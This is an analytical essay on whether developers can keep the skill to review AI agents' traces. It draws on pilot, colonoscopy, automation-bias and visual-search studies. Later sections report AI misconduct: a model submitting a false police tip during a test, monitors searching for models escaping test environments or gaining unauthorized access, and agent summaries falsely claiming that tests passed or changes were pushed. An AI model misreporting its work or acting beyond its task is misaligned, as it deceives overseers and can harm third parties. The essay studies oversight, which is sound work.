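Ephrath and Curry's result also fits the idea that controlling builds monitoring skill. All their participants were professional pilots who already knew how to land an aircraft by hand. The experiment showed that such people may detect more failures when they aren't busy flying, but it did not test people who had only ever monitored. Similarly, developers with years of programming experience might review agents well for a while after they stop steering, but we couldn't infer from their success how well the next generation will do.

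*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) found little difference in problem detection between flying by hand and flying on autopilot. Twenty licensed pilots flew a simulated twin-engine aircraft in which either an engine gradually lost power or ice built up. Each pilot met both problems twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers had expected pilots to detect the problems faster when flying by hand.

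| Problem | Average detection time by hand | Average detection time on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing engine | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Ice | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |

The engine result shows no meaningful difference between flying on autopilot and flying by hand. Most pilots on autopilot noticed a gauge showing falling engine pressure, while most flying by hand noticed the aircraft rolling and turning. The difference for ice narrowly missed statistical significance, but eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had probably been correcting for the ice without realizing it.

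No gauge showed the ice, but the autopilot was pushing the control column forward to compensate. Pilots who had their hands on the column noticed the problem about 23 seconds sooner than those who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Even so, the result suggests that feeling the controls can help when the display doesn't show the fault. People who give up control lose little of their ability to spot failures if the remaining evidence is good enough. Trace review therefore depends heavily on whether the trace contains a visible sign of the failure, as the falling gauge was.

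### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are a good test of whether experts lose their skills, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a route that pilots enter before departure.

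Casner and colleagues distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognizing that something is wrong. A 1971 experiment had already suggested that the two fade at different rates. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated considerably.

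The airline pilots showed the same division. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the relevant automation switched off, yet most could still fly accurately by hand. Some of their skills were rusty, particularly controlling speed during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away.

The 16 pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. All but one could tune the older radio equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. Their difficulty was keeping track of the flight. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which they should break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. None of the pilots practiced this kind of navigation.

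The researchers then introduced three instrument faults and switched off the system that normally warns about them, so this part of the study is the closest to reviewing an agent's work.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Flew off course or close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
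| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they had more trouble identifying it and acting in time. All five pilots who did not compare the lagging altimeter with the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

A trace reviewer can fail in the same way, by sensing that a run is wrong without finding the fault. More time should help with diagnosis, but reviewing relies mostly on skills of the cognitive kind that fades, such as following a long sequence of steps and asking whether each makes sense. A developer might still write a line of code fluently when they can no longer notice that an agent has lost track of what the code is for.

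Pilots who said they sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar faults.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated. With the flight management computer on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts about 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

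Casner and colleagues think that pilots may preserve their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does, and lose them by letting their minds wander. If so, people can stop controlling a system without losing the skill of monitoring it, and a developer who works through an agent's decisions might keep that skill. The correlations don't establish this, because pilots who were always weaker at navigation may also be more prone to daydreaming. The first correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from only 16 pilots, and the data are compatible with values from about 0.1 to 0.8.

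The researchers also did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had used less automation. They inferred the decline from poor performance on skills the pilots had once trained in. The inference is reasonable for navigation, which all 16 had practiced extensively as students. It is weaker for recognizing instrument faults, because three pilots said they had never had much training in that, and some may never have been good at it.

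### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' performance before and after their clinics introduced AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change.

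The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
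| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If adenomas were equally common among the patients in both periods, the doctors became about a fifth less likely to find one in a patient who had one. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, who suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025, in *Fortune*).

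But nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. The detection rate depends on the doctors' skill and on which patients come in, and the group of patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after it, in periods of about the same length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could have shown whether they hurried.

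The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. In 20 randomized trials, AI raised the detection rate by an average of about 8 percentage points. Yet in the Polish clinics, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The doctors may have lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, but it is at least as likely that something other than skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at finding adenomas.

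The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. It fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Clinics that started with high detection rates tended to decline the most. Unusually high rates often fall back toward the average by themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have happened here.

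Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues consider it unlikely that the skill of such experienced doctors would change much over a few months, and use this to argue against other explanations that depend on the passage of time. By the same reasoning, rapid forgetting is also unlikely. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI. If so, the doctors were looking less carefully, which they could correct much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

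Colonoscopy also differs from handing work to an agent because the doctors controlled the camera throughout, while the AI helped with detection. The closest equivalent is a reviewer who gets used to a tool that highlights suspicious steps in a trace and then has to review a trace without it. The study gives a reason to test whether such reviewers get worse, but it is weak evidence that people lose monitoring skill by giving up control.

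### Learning with an AI assistant

Unlike airline pilots and senior doctors, beginners have no skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All completed short programming tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

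The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether they saved any time to make up for learning less.

Debugging questions test whether someone can find a fault in code, so they come closer to measuring monitoring skill than anything in the cockpit studies. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this practice probably explains their better scores. Similarly, people in Kessel and Wickens's joystick study learned to recognize failures by controlling the system themselves.

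Some participants who used AI still learned, including some who let it write the code. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped participants by how they had used the assistant. The groups that had it write all the code, relied on it increasingly, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged less than 40% on the quiz. The groups that averaged 65% or more had asked only conceptual questions, requested explanations along with the code, or let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood.

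However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable people may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Some groups also contained only a few people. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not what they would remember months later. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas an agent can complete the whole task by itself, which leaves a beginner even less to work out.

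An older experiment on ships' systems avoided self-selection by assigning people to different kinds of help. Gawron describes how Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 30 maritime students deal with faults, all with help from one of two support systems. One system diagnosed the problem automatically. The other gave the same advice, but only after the student had done part of the diagnosis by entering readings from the affected parts of the ship. Students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the support, the students who had entered readings searched for faults in a more structured way.

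## Checking less when the system is usually right

A developer who knows how to spot the faulty matching rule in the sales report might still miss it because they read the summary, see that the tests passed and never open entry 5. Another developer might read entry 5 twice and see nothing wrong.

A count of missed faults can't distinguish these two developers, and neither can the sensitivity score, because a reviewer who skips an entry learns as little from it as one who can't interpret it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record which entries each reviewer opened, or tell reviewers that a run contains a fault and ask them to look again. Those who then find it quickly probably already had the skill, although the hint also makes the search easier.

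### Complacency and automation bias

A developer whose agent has fixed 60 bugs without trouble may become complacent and check less than they should, given the failure rate and the stakes. They might stop opening the traces and approve the sales-report fix after reading only its title.

Automation bias means accepting a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. A developer using the agent for the first time worries that the fix might delete real orders. The developer reads in the agent's summary that each order now appears once, and accepts this instead of counting the orders in the database. The developer has no past success with the agent to cause complacency, and did look for reassurance, but only in the agent's own account.

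Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some had an automated aid that announced important events. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

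The two problems overlap. A student who misses an event the aid didn't flag may have stopped watching the gauges, which is complacency, or may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that all was well. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traced both problems to how people divide their attention and found them in experts as well as beginners.

### An automated monitor that fails at a steady rate

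The best-known experiment on complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Participants, who were not pilots, did three tasks at once in a simulation based on flying. They kept a cursor on a target with a joystick, balanced fuel between several tanks, and supervised an automated system that was supposed to detect and correct malfunctions shown on the engine gauges. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and participants had to step in whenever the system missed one.

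For some participants, the automation was equally reliable throughout, catching either 14 or nine of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute period. For the others, it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next.

| Reliability of the automation | Missed malfunctions that participants caught |
|---|---|
| Constant | 33% |
| Changing every ten minutes | 82% |

In a second experiment, participants supervised only the gauges. They caught most of the automation's failures, whether or not its reliability was constant. People could evidently recognize a failure when they looked at the gauges, so participants in the first experiment missed many because they were attending to the joystick and the fuel. Eye tracking supports this explanation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid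 missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it.

Many developers who use agents are in a similar position, because they write code or direct a second agent while the first one works. But a faulty entry stays in the trace, so being busy when the agent makes a mistake only does harm if other work also keeps the developer from reading the trace properly later.

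The automation in the 1993 experiment also failed far more often than a good agent does. Even at its most reliable, it missed a malfunction about every five minutes. Someone reviewing a capable agent may go days without encountering a fault.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have nothing else to do. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays, and varied how many of the images contained a tool.

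| Images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools were no harder to see when they appeared in 1% of images than when they appeared in 50%. But when tools were rare, volunteers gave up on an image in less time than they needed, on average, to find one. Psychologists call the rise in misses when targets are rare the prevalence effect.

In a 2007 follow-up with more realistic baggage images, Wolfe and his colleagues found that making targets rare mainly changed the volunteers' criterion, the threshold at which they called something a target. They needed stronger evidence, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell bags with a target from bags without one, stayed about the same.

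Needing stronger evidence is partly sensible. Suppose an oddity, such as an agent editing a file without explaining why, is ten times as common in faulty runs as in sound ones. If half of all runs are faulty, a run with this oddity is faulty about 91% of the time. If only one run in 200 is faulty, that figure drops to about 5%, and most reviewers would rightly let the oddity pass. Giving up early is harder to defend, because it leaves people with less evidence to judge.

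Some of the misses came from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer and found that most of the prevalence effect disappeared, because people had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. In later experiments with harder images, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves. Trace reviewers seldom have to answer within a second or two, so haste probably doesn't cause the same misses in their work.

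Reading mammograms is closer to reviewing a finished record, because radiologists study still images at their own pace. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same 100 images as a separate set, where half showed cancer, missed 12%. But they knew the separate set was a test, and may have tried harder because of it.

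### A thousand traces

Suppose a developer reviews the traces of 1,000 runs, five of which are faulty. Like the reviewer in the earlier example before the warning, the developer catches 40% of faulty runs and rejects 10% of sound ones. On average, the developer catches two of the five faulty runs and rejects about 100 sound ones, so only about one rejection in 50 is correct.

After weeks of chasing false alarms, the developer will probably start to object less often. If the developer's sensitivity stays the same but the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, the hit rate falls to about 10% (second row below). In the last row, the developer approves everything without reading it.

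| Reviewer | Faults caught, out of 5 | Sound runs rejected, out of 995 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 100 | 90% |
| After raising the criterion | 0.5 | 10 | 98.5% |
| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |

A reviewer's share of correct verdicts rises as the reviewer becomes less useful, so reviewers who judge themselves by how often they are right are steadily encouraged to stop objecting.

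The higher criterion avoids about 90 needless rejections but lets through one and a half more faults, so it is a mistake only if a missed fault does more than about 60 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A mislabeled chart would rarely do that much harm, but a leaked customer database easily could.

### When checking less makes sense

Reviewing also takes time, so it can be rational not to open a trace at all. Reviewing every trace is worthwhile if

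p × h × L > r + (1 − p) × f × k

Here p is the share of runs that are faulty, h is the hit rate, and L is the loss from accepting a faulty run. On the right, r is the cost of reviewing one trace, f is the false-alarm rate, and k is the cost of following up a false alarm.

If a review takes ten minutes and a false alarm adds another 30, the developer with five faults in 1,000 runs should review everything only if a missed fault leads to more than about 108 hours of work. If 5% of the runs were faulty, the threshold would be about 11 hours. A developer who reads the trace of every run that changes the payment system, but skips runs that only change a button's color, may be dividing their time well.

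In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar point about the laboratory experiments. Someone with several tasks has to look away from each at times, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. They argued that researchers can't call people complacent for missing failures without first working out how often those people should have looked.

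This is a fair objection to the 1993 experiment, because Parasuraman and his colleagues didn't calculate how often participants should have looked at the gauges. But the 33% average for constant reliability includes people whose automation missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, and it is hard to see why anyone should rarely check automation like that. Participants whose automation changed in reliability also caught far more failures while doing the same three jobs, so the others could have looked more often.

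Checking less becomes complacency when the failure rate or the stakes no longer justify it. Developers can easily miss this. Someone who has let an agent make harmless changes for months may not review its work any more carefully when it starts editing the billing code, or when a new model replaces the old one.

People also tend to be too confident that the failure rate is low. The developer whose agent fixed 60 bugs without trouble might conclude that it almost never fails, but an agent that fails 5% of the time would still produce 60 sound runs in a row about one time in 20. That assumes the developer notices every failure. If they notice only 40% of failures, an agent that fails 12% of the time would be about as likely to produce 60 runs in which they see nothing wrong. Once they stop opening traces, they also won't find the silent defects that could correct their estimate.

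### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing too many of them. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are consistent with it. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%. If the two figures cover similar users and prompts, the share of prompts that users refused fell by more than half.

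Better agents propose fewer commands worth refusing, so the rise doesn't prove that people read the prompts less carefully. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would have to know what share of harmful commands users approve and whether that share rises as they see more prompts.

About a third of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

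But about 77% of respondents still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This matches the calculation above, in which checking is most worthwhile where a mistake would do the most harm. This approach works less well when the harmful action looks routine, as the edit to the sales report did.

In an experiment by Yan, summarized by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Asking people for approval therefore does not guarantee a useful check, though the result does not show whether participants skimmed the requests or read them and missed the problem.

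### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was in an automated test that required it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the false tip only in October. The public record does not establish that people failed to notice what the agent had done.

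| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | The model fills in the tip form and submits it |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the submission in its test logs |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report on this and other incidents |

The September date is less certain than the others. It comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which links to a local television station's report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date Anthropic notified the police. If the dates are right, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police.

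Both organizations had a record of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept a false tip away from detectives, but it also left the police with no reason to look at it.

A person reading the trace would have had a good chance of seeing the fault. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. An automated check for broken rules might have missed it, because the instructions told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

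The dates do not show whether anyone read this trace before September 28. If a reviewer read it in July and approved it, that was poor judgment. If nobody opened it, the delay is not evidence of how well people judge traces. Leaving it unread might still have been complacency, depending on how many such runs there were and how often they went wrong.

Anthropic did search a large number of traces that summer, but for a different kind of fault. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models to find ways they had escaped their test environments. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was already on sale and was meant to use the internet.

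Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, for cases of Claude gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An automated scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. One person working full time, at ten minutes per transcript, would need more than 750 years to read the flagged ones. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. Even if it covered the July run, the search was not designed to find a false statement on a public form.

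People who rely on searches like these can fall into automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing happened. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had identified three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed, from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered this set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to verify oversight when developers use AI to supervise AI.

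Anthropic's response suggests that it saw a weakness in its monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases the company had found as minimal.

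The police called the delay unacceptable, and they can be right even if no reviewer made a mistake. Anthropic would have paid for closer checking, while the police and the victim's family would have suffered much of the harm if detectives had followed up the tip. A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low in the calculation above and check less than it should.

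## Reading a finished record instead of watching live

In the older experiments, people usually had to deal with a failure while the system was still running. Reviewing a trace is easier in some ways and harder in others. These differences are relevant to the last two premises, that post hoc review needs both situation awareness and monitoring skill, and that the trace doesn't restore them.

### What changes once the run has ended

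| | Taking over a failing system | Reviewing a finished run |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often seconds | Minutes or hours, if the reviewer has them |
| Sign of trouble | Often an alarm or a sudden handover | Often none |
| Earlier events | Memory and the current readings | A record to reread and search |
| Outside checks | Few | Running the code, trying new inputs, asking a colleague |
| Harm | The person may still prevent it | Some may already have happened |

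Reviewers have more time than people watching live, and they don't have to rely as much on memory. They can often take half an hour to understand a run, and if they forget which file the agent changed an hour ago, they can search for it. But people search for what they already suspect, and searching the sales-report trace for errors or failed tests would turn up nothing.

Reviewers can also test the work itself. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how Weber built an exam-grading program with an AI assistant that wrote all the code. She ran each change on real data instead of reviewing the code line by line. Several defects had passed the automated tests, some because the tests used simple stand-ins for the web browser and the language model. In the most serious one, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests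 passed despite this defect, which a person noticed while using the program.

Weber developed the program, used it herself and was an expert in grading, so she could recognize a wrong result as soon as she saw it. Another reviewer might run the same program and notice nothing odd. Still, her knowledge of exams came from teaching, and she could have used it even if she hadn't written the code.

The reviewer's main disadvantage is that some mistakes can't be undone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue partly for this reason that people must assess an agent's actions during the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that 0.3% of 355,942 actions from real coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. That is about one for every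 five sessions. Many were probably harmless, since developers often delete temporary folders, but the pattern would also miss an action like submitting the false police tip.

Most code changes have no effect until somebody accepts them. A developer who reviews a pull request before merging it can still stop a bad change before it does harm, so they lose little by not having watched the agent work.

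### People who judge work they did not do

Code reviewers, financial auditors and accident investigators judge events they did not control, largely from records, so people do not need to steer a piece of work to judge it.

Victor Basili and Richard Selby tested code readers in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987). They had 32 professional programmers look for faults in small programs by reading the code, by testing it against its specification, and by running tests that covered every statement. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and they estimated the share of faults they had found most accurately when reading. Among 42 advanced students, reading did not find more faults than testing against the specification, which suggests that reading code well takes experience. The programs were short enough to read in full, but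 agents often produce far more code than that.

Auditors have a harder time, because some of the people whose books they examine are trying to deceive them. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported on nearly 2,000 frauds that employees and managers had committed against their own organizations. External auditors first detected 3% of them, while tips exposed 43%. These figures show that access to an organization's records doesn't guarantee finding what someone has hidden in them. They aren't a fair measure of auditors' judgment, because auditors check samples of transactions and look for errors large enough to mislead investors.

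Auditing standards therefore call for evidence from outside the company, which auditors can get, for example, by asking a bank directly how much an account holds. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had gone more than three years without requesting key account information from a bank in Singapore, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. A trace is better evidence than those documents because software records the tool calls and their results, although the summary is still written by the agent under review.

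Auditors also may not audit books they kept themselves. By that standard, having steered a run is partly a disadvantage in judging it. Unlike a reviewer who comes to the trace fresh, a developer who approved a bad edit halfway through has to admit a mistake to reject the result.

Accident investigators may have a year or more to work, and they know from the start that something went wrong. Trace reviewers usually lack that knowledge. Knowing the outcome helps people search a record but can distort their judgment of it. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed this distortion in a 1991 study of 112 anesthesiologists, who judged the care described in records of 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each record, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent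 reduced the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

Trace reviewers probably face the opposite distortion. Most runs end with passing tests and a confident summary, and a good ending may make a doubtful step look reasonable. Reading the summary last might reduce this effect.

These professions refute the strong version of the third premise, that only people who steered a run can judge it. They don't refute a weaker version, because they all depend on skill and on understanding the case. Code reviewers mostly get their skill from writing code, so they might lose it if agents wrote all the code. Auditors are a better counterexample because they learn by auditing under more experienced auditors, without ever having run the companies they examine.

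### The claim that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people who oversee agents can keep the skill they need, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than anyone can follow and keep asking for approval, so people take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the demanding work themselves, their critical thinking and expertise fade, and they are least prepared for the rare failures that matter most.

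Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could affect the agents too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. They present this as a possibility and don't measure it.

The argument is weakest where it applies findings about using AI to overseeing it. One of the cited studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people had delegated the writing and had not been asked to check it for mistakes. Careful checking may protect some of the skills that delegation erodes. The argument is stronger for people who oversee AI only by clicking "approve".

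Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that evaluating a document is much less demanding than following a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reply about live supervision, but it counts against extending their argument to reviewing a finished record, which is much closer to evaluating a document. They also reply that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that better reasoning has made some failures worse, such as agents inventing tools or misreporting what a tool returned. Rapid change makes finished records harder to review too, because what reviewers learn about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

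Another objection is that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose better interfaces along with training and changes to working conditions. But they argue that people need critical thinking to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. They also point out that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session of approvals. Their first point depends on critical thinking having already declined, which is the point in dispute. The others don't, since even a sharp reviewer can be misled by a plausible explanation.

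The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current rules require human oversight anyway. Developers also can't rely on users' ratings to achieve alignment, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less critical. Even an aligned agent can make mistakes, as the one in the sales-report example did while trying to do what the developer wanted.

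### Replay against a list of changes

Whether a record can restore awareness also depends on its form. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared several ways of helping people catch up after time away. Its 35 participants watched a map of about 50 aircraft around a warship and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft coming within a certain distance or suddenly losing altitude. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

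One group had only the map. Another could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed. A third had a computer-generated table of each significant change, with the time and the aircraft involved.

| Help after an interruption | Average time to report a change that happened during it |
|---|---|
| Map only | 23 seconds |
| Replay | 32 seconds |
| List of changes | 10 seconds |

People with the list missed no changes. Those with the replay reported only about half the changes that happened during interruptions. The replay was no real improvement on having no help, since people with only the map missed up to 48% of changes (St. John and Smallman, 2006, *Getting Back Up to Speed*). Yet people used the replay more than 30 times per session. St. John and colleagues think replay is appealing because it looks realistic and people overestimate how much they notice.

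In two other groups, red triangles marked the aircraft that had changed, either on the map or only during a replay. People whose markers stayed on the map missed few changes but made the most errors, because they knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. People who saw the markers only during the replay missed more changes than that group, but fewer than people who watched a replay without markers.

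Reading a trace from top to bottom is a little like watching the replay, although readers set their own pace and can stop. Developers also have something like the list, because coding tools can show a diff, which displays every line that differs between the old and new versions. People who had not been watching recovered what they had missed when they had a good record, which is evidence against the fourth premise.

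However, the researchers had told the computer in advance which changes were significant. Developers can't do that for faults they haven't thought of, so software can list every edit but can't reliably pick out the ones that matter. Participants also only had to report the changes. St. John and Smallman treat detecting a change and working out what it means as separate stages of regaining awareness, and the list mainly helps with detection. A diff of the sales-report script would show the new matching rule but not what is wrong with it.

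### What traces leave out or misstate

The list in the naval experiment was also accurate. In an agent's trace, software records the tool calls, but the agent writes the reasoning and the closing summary, and many developers read mainly the summary.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared summaries with the recorded actions in more than 5,000 coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to about 9% of the actions, mostly because summaries are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even an honest summary of that length could therefore cover no more than 7% of the actions. Reviewers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened.

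The researchers then gave an AI model only the summaries and asked it to work out what kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect. Summaries were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code as in other sessions, so an incomplete summary gives little warning of those changes.

They also found that when agents departed from their plans, the summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the work. Such a summary would especially mislead a developer who had approved the plan and then stopped watching. But part of this result comes from how the measure works. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the summary shares with the plan also appears in the record of actions, so the summary can't score as closer to the plan. This guarantees some link between abandoning a plan and writing a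 summary that resembles it. The measure also sorts all actions into six broad types, so it is too coarse to show that any particular summary was false.

Individual claims give clearer evidence. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the record showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. A reviewer can catch that false claim by looking for the test command, without knowing anything about the program. Another agent said it had sent its changes to the shared repository when it hadn't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found that the recorded actions supported 36. The sample left out claims that a simple text match could settle, so most summaries are probably more accurate than that.

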